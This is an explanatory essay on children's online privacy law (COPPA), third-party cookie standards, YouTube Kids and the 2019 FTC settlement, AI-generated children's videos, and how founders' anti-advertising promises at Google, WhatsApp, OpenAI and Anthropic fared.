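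How much a site must involve a parent depends on how it will use a child's data. Suppose a nine-year-old wants to send an electronic postcard. Under the original rule, the site could collect the e-mail addresses, send the card and then delete the addresses without contacting a parent. To send her a regular newsletter, it had to tell a parent and offer a chance to refuse. To collect her home address for its own use, it needed a parent's consent, but an e-mail from the parent was enough if the site confirmed it with a second message or a call. To give that address to another company, or to let her post in a chat room, it needed stronger proof of consent, such as a signed form or a call from the parent to a toll-free number.

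COPPA kept a place for self-regulation through its safe harbors. An industry group can write its own guidelines and ask the FTC to approve them. A site that joins an approved program may face the program's review and discipline instead of a formal FTC investigation. Unlike the guidelines of 1997, these programs operate alongside a law that also binds companies that don't join.

### What the law took over and who wanted it

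Much of COPPA began as voluntary rules or proposals. Center for Digital Democracy (2015), written by CME's successor organization, traces COPPA's principles to the KidsCom letter. The three situations in which CARU required advance consent also appear in the FTC's 1998 recommendation to Congress. COPPA went further than CARU by requiring consent by default, with listed exceptions.

The law was much weaker than what CME had first asked for. In 1996 CME wanted companies to stop collecting personal information from children altogether and to keep product characters from interacting with them. In 1997 it also proposed a ban on offering children free merchandise in exchange for data. Congress regulated how companies handled children's data but mostly left the selling techniques alone. Kellogg's could still send a five-year-old regular messages from its elves, as long as it had told a parent and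 given the parent a chance to refuse.

The FTC told the Senate that a law would create a "level playing field", which should have appealed to any firm already asking for consent. In the earlier example of four firms, the only firm keeping the norm would gain 18 if a law bound everyone, but each of its three rivals would lose 11. Only 1 percent of sites required consent, so very few firms stood to gain from a law. That may be why trade groups were still defending self-regulation in the summer of 1998, although the safe harbors later offered them a continuing role.

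### Whether companies obeyed

The FTC surveyed children's sites again in April 2001, a year after the rules took effect. *Protecting Children's Privacy Under COPPA* (2002) gives the results, which can be compared with the count made before the law.

| | March 1998 | April 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Children's sites surveyed | 212 | 144 |
| Collected identifying information | 88% | 72% |
| Of sites collecting data, posted a privacy policy | 24% | 89% |
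| Of sites collecting data, asked for a postal address | 49% | 14% |
| Of sites collecting data, asked for a telephone number | 24% | 9% |

The samples differ, and the earlier one included some sites for teenagers, so the exact changes are unreliable. As a rough comparison, about 92 percent of sites for adults collected personal information in 1998, and 93 percent of a different sample did in 1999, so sites in general were not giving up data collection. The law is the most likely reason that children's sites collected less.

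Sites complied much better with the rule on posting a policy than with the rules on parents' control. Of the 104 sites that collected data in 2001, 47 percent had a visible way to notify parents or get their consent, and another 18 percent may have qualified for an exception. The remaining 35 percent appeared to need consent but showed no sign of asking for it. Only about half of the privacy policies stated that parents could review their child's data. As in 1998, staff could not see what a company did with the data after collecting it.

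That became a bigger problem with phone apps, which can send data without asking the child anything. Many contain code from advertising and analytics companies. Since 2013, COPPA's rules have treated identifiers that can track a device across services as personal information. In *"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"* (2018), Reyes and colleagues automatically ran 5,855 popular free children's apps for Android phones and recorded what data they sent and where. Most potentially violated COPPA, mainly because of other companies' code. Nineteen percent sent identifiers or other personal data through code whose terms prohibited its use in children's apps. Many of the companies supplying the code offered settings that would have limited tracking, but most developers either did not use them or did not pass them on correctly.

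These were potential violations rather than legal findings. Even so, the law had plainly not ensured the consent it required. COPPA made the norm enforceable, but someone still had to inspect thousands of apps, and for most of the law's history no one could do that cheaply.

The FTC has since strengthened the rules with amendments published on April 22, 2025. Most companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply, though safe harbor programs had earlier deadlines for some of their reports, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The original rules already let parents accept a site's own use of their child's data while refusing its disclosure to third parties. According to another law firm, Finnegan, companies must now get separate consent for that disclosure and face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

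Industry won some arguments. The Toy Association (2026) told its members that the deadline matched the one it had requested, and that a company does not need new consent if it is only adding another recipient of the data.

### Barring children on paper

A company can avoid most of the cost of complying with COPPA by announcing that children may not use its service. A general-audience site has duties only toward children it knows about. It can set a minimum age of 13, accept whatever birth year a visitor types in, and avoid learning more about the visitor's age. A ten-year-old who types a false year has no protection, and the parents receive no notice. Critics argue that the law encouraged companies to do this instead of building services that were safe for children.

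The 2001 survey covered only sites aimed mainly at children, so it can't resolve this objection. If children move to general-audience sites, compliance on children's sites can improve while the norm covers less of what children do online. The FTC's 2019 settlement over YouTube concerned children's viewing on a general-audience service.

Companies have one legitimate reason not to check ages, which is that checking requires collecting data, some of it from children whose parents have not consented. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the FTC said on February 25, 2026, that it would not enforce the consent rule against companies that collect children's data to verify age, provided they otherwise comply with COPPA. That makes checking less risky, but COPPA still doesn't require general-audience sites to check ages.

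### A privacy standard that browser makers ignored

A limit on online tracking from the same years never became American law. It concerned cookies, small pieces of text that a website stores in a visitor's browser and reads on the next visit. A cookie lets an online shop remember what is in a customer's basket. But a page can also load an advertisement from another company, which can set its own cookie. If that company places advertisements on thousands of sites, it can recognize the same browser on all of them and build a record of what the user reads.

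In February 1996, engineers drafting a standard for cookies decided that third-party cookies threatened privacy. They belonged to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open body that writes technical standards for the internet but cannot compel anyone to follow them. David Kristol of Bell Labs and Lou Montulli of the browser company Netscape wrote the standard, RFC 2109, which was published in February 1997. It required browsers to refuse third-party cookies in most cases. Browser makers could offer a setting that allowed them, but it had to be off by default.

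Netscape and Microsoft, which made the leading browsers, left third-party cookies on. Both gave their browsers away and sold server software to businesses with websites. Those businesses wanted advertising, and many advertising networks wanted to target particular users. Blocking the cookies would have protected people who paid the browser makers nothing, but it would have hurt the businesses that bought their server software.

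The advertising networks also protested. They hardly existed when the engineers began work in December 1995, but some had built their businesses on third-party cookies by the time the standard was published fourteen months later. The engineers had essentially finished after seven months, and approval and publication took the other seven. If the standard had been published in the summer of 1996, fewer companies would have stood to lose from it. But earlier publication probably would not have changed the interests of the browser makers, who were the ones who had to act.

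The two browsers also handled some of the standard's new features differently, so the engineers had to revise it. The revised standard, finished in October 2000, kept the restriction on third-party cookies, and the browser makers largely ignored it too. Netscape let users turn off third-party cookies, but few people change such settings. WebSideStory, a company that measured web traffic, found in 2001 that users had rejected fewer than 1 percent of cookies in more than a billion page views.

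The rule was as easy to check as the broadcasters' cap on advertising minutes, since anyone could install a browser and look at its settings. But the FCC regulated the stations, while Netscape and Microsoft risked little more than bad publicity if they broke the rule, so being able to spot a breach mattered much less.

Cookies have kept many of their early problems. *Cookies* (van Kesteren and Hofmann, 2026), a draft of a new standard, acknowledges "historical infelicities that degrade their security and privacy". Apple, which earns most of its money from devices and services, eventually made its Safari browser block third-party cookies by default. Google, which depends much more on advertising, announced a similar change for its Chrome browser in 2020 but later abandoned it.

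## Children's video on YouTube: norms applied to uploads

Children's videos can appear on YouTube without anyone's approval, whereas earlier norms in children's media relied on someone reviewing material first. The makers of *Sesame Street* tested segments on children before broadcasting them, and a station manager chose what to show on Saturday morning. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter* (2019) cited estimates that more than 23 million YouTube channels were uploading a combined 500 hours of video every minute. At that rate, watching each day's uploads once would take 90,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

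### From editors to filters

An editor keeps a program off the air until someone has judged it suitable, whereas a filter lets a video through unless software or a viewer's complaint stops it. With a filter, children can therefore see videos that nobody has checked.

YouTube Kids, the company's app for children, had more than 11 million weekly viewers in November 2017. At that scale, even a very accurate filter makes many mistakes. If one viewer in a thousand came across an unsuitable video each week, that would be more than 11,000 viewers.

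Software also chooses which video to suggest next. In Brookings' *Behind the Screen* (2026), a panel discussion, Rachel Franz of the campaign group Fairplay said that YouTube measures success by how long children keep watching, because longer viewing brings in more advertising money and more data. Uploaders learn what kinds of videos the software suggests. In *Something Is Wrong On the Internet*, Bridle (2017) counted at least 17 million versions of one nursery rhyme, "Finger Family", many with titles that strung together popular search terms. Some came from real performers and others looked automated, and Bridle often couldn't tell which were which.

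Bridle also noticed that familiar characters no longer indicated quality. A parent who saw Peppa Pig on television knew that a company had made the episode with care. A search for Peppa Pig on YouTube mixed official episodes with pirated copies and imitations, including one in which a dentist tortures her. A broadcaster that showed this could have lost viewers, advertisers and perhaps its license, while the person who uploaded it might be anonymous, live abroad and risk losing only a channel.

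### The promises of YouTube Kids

YouTube Kids opened in the United States on February 23, 2015. In its launch post, YouTube (2015) told parents they could "rest a little easier" because the app's videos were "narrowed down to content appropriate for kids". The app was free and carried advertising. It had a timer, and parents could turn off search.

Campaigners complained to the FTC about the advertising within six weeks (Fairplay, *Advocates File FTC Complaint Against Google’s YouTube Kids*, 2015). In May they added a complaint about the videos themselves (Fairplay, *Advocates Charge Google with Deceiving Parents about Content on YouTube Kids*, 2015).

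| What Google told parents | What the campaigners found in the app |
|---|---|
| The videos are appropriate for children | Sexual language over cartoons, knife juggling, people tasting battery acid |
| Software, staff samples and users' reports screen out worrying topics | Adults discussing child suicide and pornography, jokes about pedophilia |
| No food or drink advertising | A McDonald's channel that included Happy Meal commercials, and advertising for alcohol |

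The campaigners were looking for bad examples, so their list doesn't show how often a child would have come across one. But a four-year-old could search the app by voice, and none of these videos should have passed a filter designed for that age.

The McDonald's channel showed that a ban on food advertisements does little if a restaurant chain can upload its commercials as videos. Rules had long kept children's programs apart from commercials on television, but they applied to stations and cable companies, not apps. The campaigners also suspected that toy makers were paying some of the people who opened toys on camera. Google might not know about such a payment, whereas a television producer would normally have known who was paying for the show. In November 2015 the campaigners filed further complaints asking the FTC to investigate 17 food and drink companies for breaking their own pledges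 not to market junk food to children, according to Fairplay's *Advocates To FTC* (2015).

YouTube's wording had already changed by then. In October 2015, YouTube wrote on its official blog that it always tried to make the app's videos family-friendly, "but no system is perfect", and asked parents to flag anything that worried them. This statement, made less than eight months after the launch post, was more honest but promised less, and it relied on parents for some of the screening.

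From August 2016, parents could avoid the paid advertisements by subscribing to YouTube Red, at first in three countries. As with *Highlights* magazine, children got the stricter version if their parents could pay for it.

### The disturbing videos of 2017

In November 2017 the New York Times reported that videos made to look like children's cartoons but containing frightening or violent scenes were getting into YouTube Kids. Malik Ducard, who ran YouTube's family and learning content, called them "the extreme needle in the haystack", according to an extract in Dailymotion's *On YouTube Kids, Startling Videos Slip Past Filters*.

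On November 22 YouTube announced that it had closed more than 50 channels in a week and removed thousands of videos under its rules on endangering children. It had also removed advertisements from 3.5 million videos since June under a policy against showing family characters behaving violently or offensively. The second figure shows the scale of the problem and that some of these videos had been eligible to earn money. Sophos reported that BBC Newsround later found more unsuitable videos in the app, including one on sharpening knives, and that YouTube apologized again.

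In *Disturbed YouTube for Kids*, Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues (2019) measured how common such videos were on the main site, because YouTube gave researchers no way to collect videos from the app. Two of the researchers and 76 students labeled 4,797 videos, with three people judging each one. The team used the labels to train software that told suitable from unsuitable videos with 84.3 percent accuracy. The software classed 0.5 percent of ordinary child-related videos as inappropriate for children aged one to five, compared with 1.1 percent of videos found through search terms linked to the scandal.

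The researchers then simulated a toddler who started from a suitable search, such as "Peppa Pig", and clicked on suggestions at random. The chance of reaching an inappropriate video within ten clicks was 3.5 percent. If a child did this once a day, with the same risk each time, the chance of seeing at least one in a month would be about 66 percent. Ducard's description and the parents' alarm could therefore both be reasonable, because such videos can be rare in the collection even if a child is likely to see one eventually. The percentages are rough because the software made errors and even the human judges agreed only moderately.

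YouTube had removed just 20.5 percent of the videos that people had labeled disturbing, and those in the sample had been online for an average of 942 days. Some may have been acceptable for adults, so leaving them on the main site did not always break YouTube's rules. A follow-up study, *YouTubers Not madeForKids* (2022), found some of these videos still online in May 2022, two years after researchers had published the list identifying them.

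YouTube made its most substantial change to the app in April 2018. Beser (2018) announced in *Introducing new choices for parents to further customize YouTube Kids* that parents could choose collections from partners such as Sesame Workshop and would later be able to pick every video themselves. Turning off search would now limit the app to channels that YouTube's staff had verified, which it evidently had not done before.

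These controls restored editorial selection, but only for families who chose it. The larger, filtered collection remained available, and parents had to know about the settings to use them. Many children also never used the app. *COPPAcalypse?* (Johnson, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites 2019 surveys which found that 39 percent of British children aged five to seven used only YouTube Kids, and that just 23 percent of American children aged eight to twelve had ever tried it. Even if the app had kept all its promises, most older children would have been watching elsewhere.

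### The 2019 settlement

YouTube said its main site was for people aged 13 and over, so COPPA applied only if the company knew it was collecting data from younger children. After campaigners complained in April 2018, the FTC and New York's attorney general gathered evidence that YouTube knew.

According to the FTC, Google told the toy maker Mattel in sales presentations that YouTube led the top television channels in reaching children aged 6 to 11, and told Hasbro, another toy maker, that it was the "#1 website regularly visited by kids". YouTube's system had rated millions of videos as suitable for ages up to seven, and staff had checked some by hand for YouTube Kids. The same videos still carried advertisements based on tracking on the main site. Yet YouTube told one advertising company that it had no users under 13, so its channels did not need to comply with COPPA.

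Google agreed on September 4, 2019, to pay $136 million to the FTC and $34 million to New York, a total of $170 million. The previous record for a COPPA case was $5.7 million, according to Collins in *FTC Reaches Landmark Settlement Regarding Kids’ Privacy*. But the penalty looks smaller beside YouTube's earnings. Johnson and colleagues cite an industry estimate that YouTube received 23 percent of the $1.2 billion spent worldwide on digital advertising to children in 2019, or about $276 million. If YouTube kept its usual 45 percent and passed the rest to channels, the penalty equaled about sixteen months of its share. The rule against tracking children by device had applied for much longer, since 2013, though YouTube would have earned some of the money without tracking anyone.

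The settlement also required YouTube to let channel owners identify videos directed to children. Since January 2020, uploaders have had to say whether each video or channel is "made for kids". On videos with that label, YouTube stopped showing personalized advertisements and turned off comments, subscriber notifications and saving to playlists for all viewers. It could still show advertisements based on the video's content, which usually earn less. Lerman and O'Brien (2019), in *How YouTube is tweaking what its kid viewers see*, note that Google did not start asking parents for consent on the main site. It no longer needed consent because it had agreed to stop collecting the data.

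### Who answers for the label

The new system made uploaders responsible for data they didn't collect. Collins explains that the FTC's chairman and another commissioner regarded each channel as an "operator" under COPPA, because its owner could choose whether to allow targeted advertising. But YouTube warned owners who considered turning it off that they might lose significant revenue, and they could not negotiate their share of the revenue.

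An uploader who mislabeled a children's video risked a penalty of up to $42,530. Suppose the video would earn $1,000 with personalized advertising and $250 without it. An uploader who cares only about money would gain by mislabeling it unless the chance of paying the full penalty is above about 1.8 percent. A famous American toy company might well face a risk that high, but a small channel in another country almost certainly doesn't.

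Slaughter voted against the settlement for this reason. She expected companies such as Mattel to label their videos honestly, since they earned most of their money from toys, but she expected many smaller channels to lie. She compared the order to a fence with only three sides because it did not require YouTube to check the labels. YouTube also earned more from a mislabeled video, and it could use the uploader's answer as evidence that it hadn't known children were watching.

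YouTube had a legal duty to act on uploaders' labels identifying children's videos. It also voluntarily committed to using software to find children's videos that uploaders had not labeled.

### What happened to children's channels

Many channel owners feared that losing personalized advertising would ruin them. Some who had tried turning it off saw their advertising prices fall by 60 to 90 percent. Johnson and colleagues studied what happened next at 5,066 of the most popular American channels in education, entertainment, and film and animation. About 14 percent mostly made children's videos, 12 percent made a mix of children's and other videos, and the rest made videos for other audiences.

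Children's channels might have produced less in 2020 for many reasons, so the researchers used the other channels to estimate what would have happened without the settlement. Suppose children's channels went from ten videos a month to nine, while other channels went from ten to eleven. If both groups would have changed by the same amount without the settlement, children's channels would also have reached eleven, so the effect of the settlement is a fall from eleven to nine, or 18 percent. The researchers compared the period before the announcement in September 2019 with the period after the changes in January 2020, leaving out the months between.

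The published version of *COPPAcalypse?* reports the same main results as the March 2024 conference paper. Johnson and colleagues reported a smaller fall in output in slides they presented in Boston in 2024.

| Change at children's channels | March 2024 paper | 2024 slides | Published version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos released | −18% | −13% | −18% |
| Views | −20% | −22% | −20% |
| Share of original material | −11% | −11% | −9% |
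| Videos with captions written by people | −27% | −26% | −28% |
| Viewers' ratings | −10% | −10% | −9% |

The estimates are stable enough that a real fall is likely, though its size depends on the method. Results for mixed channels varied more. The March paper reports that they released 16 percent fewer videos, but an alternative calculation in the slides gives a fall of about 5 percent.

The comparison has weaknesses. The pandemic closed schools a few weeks into the new system and may have affected children's channels differently from others. If some owners switched from children's videos to other kinds, they may also have changed the market for the comparison group. And because YouTube removed personalized advertising and several features at once, the results don't show which mattered more. The March paper lists personalized search and recommendations among the losses. That would help explain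 why smaller channels lost more views while the top quarter showed no significant change, since small channels depend on software to find the few viewers who would like them.

### Lost programs or unlawful revenue

On one reading, children lost programs they liked and sometimes learned from. According to the slides, output fell similarly among educational channels. Channels also reused more old material and wrote fewer captions, which can help children learn to read, so the settlement didn't just remove the worst videos. The researchers conclude that, by conventional economic reasoning, producers and viewers were probably worse off, though better privacy was a benefit.

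Fairplay, which had led the 2018 complaint, argued in *What Changes at YouTube Mean For Kids* that children's videos had been so profitable "specifically because YouTube was placing illegal behavioral ads on them". On that view, the supply of videos before 2020 was never a fair baseline. Fairplay also argued that children need good programs rather than endless ones, and that they already had access to more media than at any time in history.

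The figures are consistent with both readings. The study estimates how much of the supply depended on tracking and the other features, and Fairplay is right that nobody was entitled to that revenue. But removing unlawful revenue removes good videos along with bad ones. Like Britain's limits on junk-food advertising, the settlement made good programs harder to fund.

Fairplay wanted a $100 million fund for ad-free children's media. Google announced a fund of that size, to be spent over three years, but did not limit it to ad-free programs. At about $33 million a year, it was roughly an eighth of the estimated $276 million that advertisers had spent on children's videos on YouTube in 2019. It could support some good producers but not replace the business that advertising had funded.

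### Disney's labels

The next major case involved Disney, a company that Slaughter might have expected to behave well. In September 2025 the FTC announced that Disney would pay $10 million to settle charges that it had mislabeled children's videos. Disney had labeled whole channels instead of individual videos, so a children's video uploaded to a channel marked "not made for kids" automatically got that label. The videos included material from *Frozen*, *Toy Story* and *Coco*.

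YouTube told Disney in mid-2020 that it had corrected the labels on more than 300 of Disney's videos. According to the FTC, Disney kept its policy, and more mislabeled videos followed. YouTube's voluntary checks caught many errors, but they didn't catch all of them or change how Disney worked. The FTC's account doesn't show that Disney meant to deceive anyone. A company could mislabel videos this way by choosing the easier setting and not revisiting it, especially when the mistake brought in more advertising money.

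The FTC reported that a federal judge has since approved the settlement. It requires Disney to review its videos, unless YouTube starts to determine the ages of all its users or stops letting uploaders apply the label. Either change would take the decision away from uploaders, who have made it since 2020. Parents have also sued channel owners. The *Sixth Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) names Mattel, Hasbro and DreamWorks among the defendants, alongside Google.

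### AI-generated videos for young children

A studio might release a few animated videos a month, but Franz told the Brookings panel that some channels using AI now release thousands. In a February 2026 investigation for the New York Times, *How generated AI videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed*, Lajka found AI videos from channels that claimed to teach toddlers about letters and animals. In one version of "Old MacDonald Had a Farm", a horse with two arms and four legs hatches from an egg.

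Lajka's team watched popular children's channels and then scrolled through Shorts, YouTube's feed of brief videos, for fifteen minutes. More than 40 percent of the videos in the feed appeared to have AI visuals, according to Futurism's *Shorts™ Circuit*. Fortune (2026) reported that the newspaper also found such videos throughout YouTube Kids. The 40 percent figure is based on short sessions and judgments about what looked artificial, so it can't be taken as the average for all children.

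The video company Kapwing looked beyond children's content and found that 278 channels among 15,000 of the most popular posted only AI videos (Dömös, 2026, *Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat*). That is less than 2 percent, but together they had 63 billion views and earned an estimated $117 million a year.

These videos can make money even at the lower advertising prices for children's videos. Suppose a studio spends $4,000 on a video and someone using AI spends $10, and each video earns $5,000 with personalized advertising or $1,250 without it. Without personalized advertising, the studio's $1,000 profit becomes a $2,750 loss, but the AI video still makes a $1,240 profit. The rule that protected children's privacy may therefore have left the market more open to cheap videos, though no study has tested this. Jenny Radesky, a pediatrician on the Brookings panel, worried that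 cheap videos would crowd out better ones. Her research group has found that children in lower-income families are more likely to watch YouTube regularly, so they may see more of the videos it recommends.

In April 2026 Fairplay organized a letter from more than 200 organizations and experts to the heads of YouTube and Google. According to Tubefilter's *200 experts tell YouTube to stop recommending AI slop to kids* (2026), the signers included the American Federation of Teachers. Three months later, Franz said that parents still had no setting to turn AI videos off, even in YouTube Kids, and that Google was investing in AI channels for babies and toddlers.

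YouTube has closed some channels but has relied mainly on restricting which ones can earn advertising revenue. Constantin reported in June that it had shut 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views (*YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, 2026). In July, according to TechNews, it barred channels from earning advertising revenue if they uploaded large amounts of repetitive, low-quality or emotionally manipulative video, or used AI-generated people to discuss sensitive subjects (*YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」！鎖定 AI 公式化與情緒操弄影片，收緊營利規則*, 2026). YouTube still allows AI videos (McClure, *YouTube explains its AI slop policy*, 2026).

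Many people make these videos for money, so cutting off their pay may work better than removing videos one at a time. But it applies to channels that YouTube has already identified, and toddlers can still watch their videos. YouTube also has to tell careless automation from careful work that looks similar. Constantin found that people who make their own videos without showing their faces complained that the crackdown had penalized them too.

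## Founders' promises when owners or revenue change

Google's founders once warned that advertising would bias a search engine, but Google, which owns YouTube, now earns most of its money from advertising. The founders of WhatsApp, a messaging service, never gave up their dislike of advertising, but they sold the company, and eleven years later the buyer put advertisements in the app. A founder's conviction protects a norm only while the founder has the power to decide and can afford to uphold it.

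A sale gives the buyer that power at once, while raising capital can transfer it gradually. Suppose two founders own a whole company and issue new shares four times, each time giving investors a fifth of the enlarged company. The founders' stake falls to 80 percent, then 64, 51 and 41 percent. The other shareholders can now outvote them on a limit they still believe in, although neither founder has sold a share. Companies often prevent this by giving founders' shares extra votes. With ten votes for each founder's share and one for every other share, these founders would still cast 87 percent of the votes.

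A new source of revenue makes it harder to say no, even though it doesn't change anyone's voting power. Once advertising funds part of a free service, dropping the ads means cutting the service or finding the money elsewhere. By then the company has also hired people to sell more ads.

### What Google's founders warned about

*The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998) presented a prototype of Google that Brin and Page had built at Stanford University, and included an appendix on advertising. One of the prototype's top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers. Brin and Page thought a search engine that sold advertisements to phone companies would have trouble justifying that result to those companies. They had also noticed that a major search engine did not return a large airline's homepage for a search on the airline's name. The airline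 had bought an expensive advertisement tied to that search, and would not have needed it if the search engine had been better.

They therefore expected such search engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". Hidden bias worried them most. A search company called OpenText caused an uproar when it reportedly sold the top places in its results. But a search engine could move friendly companies up slightly, and even experts would struggle to notice.

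This was a prediction, not a promise, and the proposed remedy was a transparent search engine run by academics. Google instead became a company, took $25 million from venture investors in 1999 and began selling search advertisements the next year. It did adopt a narrower norm of labelling advertisements and not selling places in the ordinary results. That norm rules out paid placement of the OpenText kind, but companies still routinely buy advertisements on searches for their own names, as the airline did.

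The narrower norm has lasted better in wording than in practice. Battelle (2007) reread the appendix nine years later in *For What It's Worth* and complained that the number of advertisements in Google's results was creeping up. In 2013 the FTC told search companies that the features separating advertisements from ordinary results had become less noticeable.

Brin and Page stayed in charge of Google and chose advertising as the way to provide the return their investors had wanted from the start. Outside shareholders did not force this on them. When Google sold shares to the public in 2004, the founders kept shares with ten votes each and could have blocked almost any change they disliked.

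### WhatsApp's promise

Jan Koum and Brian Acton launched WhatsApp in 2009, after a combined twenty years at Yahoo, where they worked partly on advertising. They charged users $1 a year after a free first year. Fortune (2025) reports that Koum kept a note from Acton taped to his desk that read "No Ads! No Games! No Gimmicks!"

Koum explained WhatsApp's ban on advertising in a 2012 post, and new users saw a link to it when they downloaded the app (Mother Jones, *WhatsApp, Bought by Facebook for $19 Billion, Promotes a Radical Anti-Corporate Message*, 2014). He disliked the way ads interrupt people. He also wrote that at every company selling ads, many of the engineers collect and sort personal data (quoted in Gruber, 2025). A ban on advertising would therefore also remove the main reason to collect that data.

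Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp for $19 billion in February 2014, when the service had 450 million users. That is about $42 per user, or 42 years of the $1 annual fee. The fee alone could not justify the price unless WhatsApp grew enormously, though Facebook may have had other reasons to pay it, such as preventing another company from buying a fast-growing rival.

After the sale, Koum called rumors of changes to users' privacy "careless and inaccurate". According to Netimperative, he said he would not have agreed to a deal that required WhatsApp to change its core policies. He may well have believed this, but a founder's blog post could not bind the new owner.

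In January 2016 WhatsApp dropped its fee because many of its nearly one billion users had no debit or credit card (Fortune, 2016). The reason was sensible, and the change made the service free for poorer users, but it also ended the revenue that had replaced advertising. In August 2016 WhatsApp began sharing data with Facebook. Griffin (2016) pointed out in *WhatsApp data sharing with Facebook* that Koum's own 2012 post explained what was wrong with that decision.

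Users had no obvious way to enforce the founders' promise, but a regulator could penalize a company for misleading it. Facebook had told the European Commission during the merger review that it could not reliably match WhatsApp and Facebook accounts. In 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information.

The founders had one contractual protection, which Acton described to Forbes in 2018. Both could collect all their remaining Facebook stock at once if the company began making money from WhatsApp without their consent. When Acton tried to use the clause, Facebook replied that it was only exploring the idea. He left in 2017, giving up about $850 million, and Koum announced his departure the next year. The clause would have compensated the founders, but not users, for a broken promise.

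In June 2025, WhatsApp began showing advertisements in the part of the app where people post disappearing photos and videos, but not between private messages. This ended its original rule of no advertising but kept a narrower rule of no advertising in conversations. Users still benefited from the delay, because they had gone eleven years after the sale to Facebook without seeing an advertisement in WhatsApp. Facebook could wait because it had plenty of other income during those years and its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controlled most of the shareholder votes.

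### How advertising came to ChatGPT

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expressed similar doubts about advertising but never ruled it out. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Sam Altman*), he said that he "kind of" hated advertisements and liked knowing that advertisers had not influenced ChatGPT's answers. He thought OpenAI could pay for its computing without advertising. When Fridman said he would not want to rule out advertising completely, Altman replied, "I'm not saying that." The same year, he told an audience at Harvard that combining advertising with AI was "uniquely unsettling" and called advertising a last resort.

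Sam Altman's tone on advertising changed during 2025, according to Search Engine Land's *Sam Altman's ChatGPT pivot*. In March he preferred the idea of taking a commission of about 2 percent on purchases users made through ChatGPT's research tool. By mid-year he was "not totally against" advertising, and later he praised Instagram's ads for showing him things he wanted to buy.

Money is the most likely explanation. OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). Most ChatGPT users don't pay, and *ChatGPT Shows Ads* notes that OpenAI, unlike its largest rivals, has no other business to cover the cost. Altman could have meant what he said in 2024 and faced a different choice by 2026.

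Competition briefly delayed OpenAI's move into advertising. PPC Land reports that Altman declared a "code red" on December 2, 2025, and paused work on advertising so that staff could concentrate on improving ChatGPT as Google's chatbot caught up. OpenAI announced its advertising plans on January 16, 2026, and began showing advertisements in the United States on February 9, to adults on its free and $8-a-month plans. Advertisers initially paid $60 per thousand views and had to commit at least $200,000.

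OpenAI's advertising business grew quickly. On August 31, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year. That is roughly $1 a year for each of its just over one billion weekly users, the same as WhatsApp's old fee. It is also only about 7 percent of the projected loss, so OpenAI has a strong reason to earn more from each user. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, by October 21 advertisers could reach people in 89 countries, and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns.

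### The limits on ChatGPT's advertisements

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out principles before the first advertisement ran. Advertisements would not influence answers, advertisers would not see conversations, users would always have some way to avoid advertisements, and OpenAI would not design ChatGPT to maximize the time people spent in it. It also listed limits for the test period. In February, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) repeated most of them and said the company would expand "as safeguards mature".

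The later rules come from OpenAI's *Ad policies*, last updated on November 20, and from a help page, OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*.

| January and February 2026 | October and November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Only logged-in users | Logged-out users as well |
| Below the answer | Also, in a test, while ChatGPT is making an image |
| Nothing near health, mental health or politics | Nothing near politics or conversations about someone's own health, but medical, legal and financial advice no longer blocked by default |
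| The most relevant advertisement comes first | Relevance and the advertiser's bid both count |
| No influence on answers, and no access to conversations | Unchanged |
| Ad-free paid plans, and a free option with fewer messages | Unchanged |

The wording of OpenAI's principles has not changed, but several limits on the advertising test have loosened within ten months. OpenAI had warned that the test would expand, so this is not simply a broken promise. Still, the health rule now protects users less than the old one did. The February wording ruled out advertisements beside an answer comparing migraine drugs in general terms. A user might now see one there, though not when discussing their own serious illness, where the rule should still prevent it.

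OpenAI recorded the change in the policy's April changelog, where it called the new rule "more precise". Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) found in August that OpenAI had updated the original announcement three times without correcting the old statement, so a reader of that page would not learn of the change. The article also describes a test by SE Ranking, a company that sells advertising-tracking software. Advertisements appeared on 28.69 percent of the test's commercial healthcare questions. These were shopping questions rather than private medical conversations, so the figure does not show that OpenAI broke its rules.

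Altman expects the most important principle to hold because users would reject a breach. In February 2026 Anthropic ran commercials that mocked the idea of a chatbot slipping advertising into its advice. Altman replied that OpenAI would never run advertisements in the way the commercials showed, and that "we know our users would reject that" (quoted in Reece, 2026). He is probably right about advertising that obvious. But Brin and Page had worried about bias that users could not see, and a chatbot's answers are even harder to check than a list of links, because there is often no single correct recommendation. A researcher could ask the same questions from a free account and an ad-free one and compare the answers, but this would miss a bias that OpenAI had built into the model itself, since it would affect both accounts.

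Some advertising is also becoming conversational. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test in September of sponsored agents, which are chatbots run for a business that users can talk to after clicking its ad. Users have to choose to open one, so the answer-independence rule still applies to ChatGPT's own replies. But they may then spend much of a shopping decision talking to a seller's chatbot.

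### Anthropic's pledge and Google's position

In February 2026, Anthropic promised in *Claude is a space to think* that its chatbot, Claude, would stay free of advertising, with no sponsored links beside users' conversations. The pledge still stood in October, when the company filed to sell shares to the public. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no plan for advertising in the filing.

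Anthropic's pledge to keep Claude free of ads has probably cost it little so far, because its revenue comes from businesses and subscribers. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $33 billion a year at that rate. Even if it could match OpenAI's $1 billion from advertising, its revenue would rise by only 3 percent, and it might lose customers who chose Claude because it had no ads. Keeping the pledge would be much better evidence of conviction if Anthropic had hundreds of millions of free users and was short of money.

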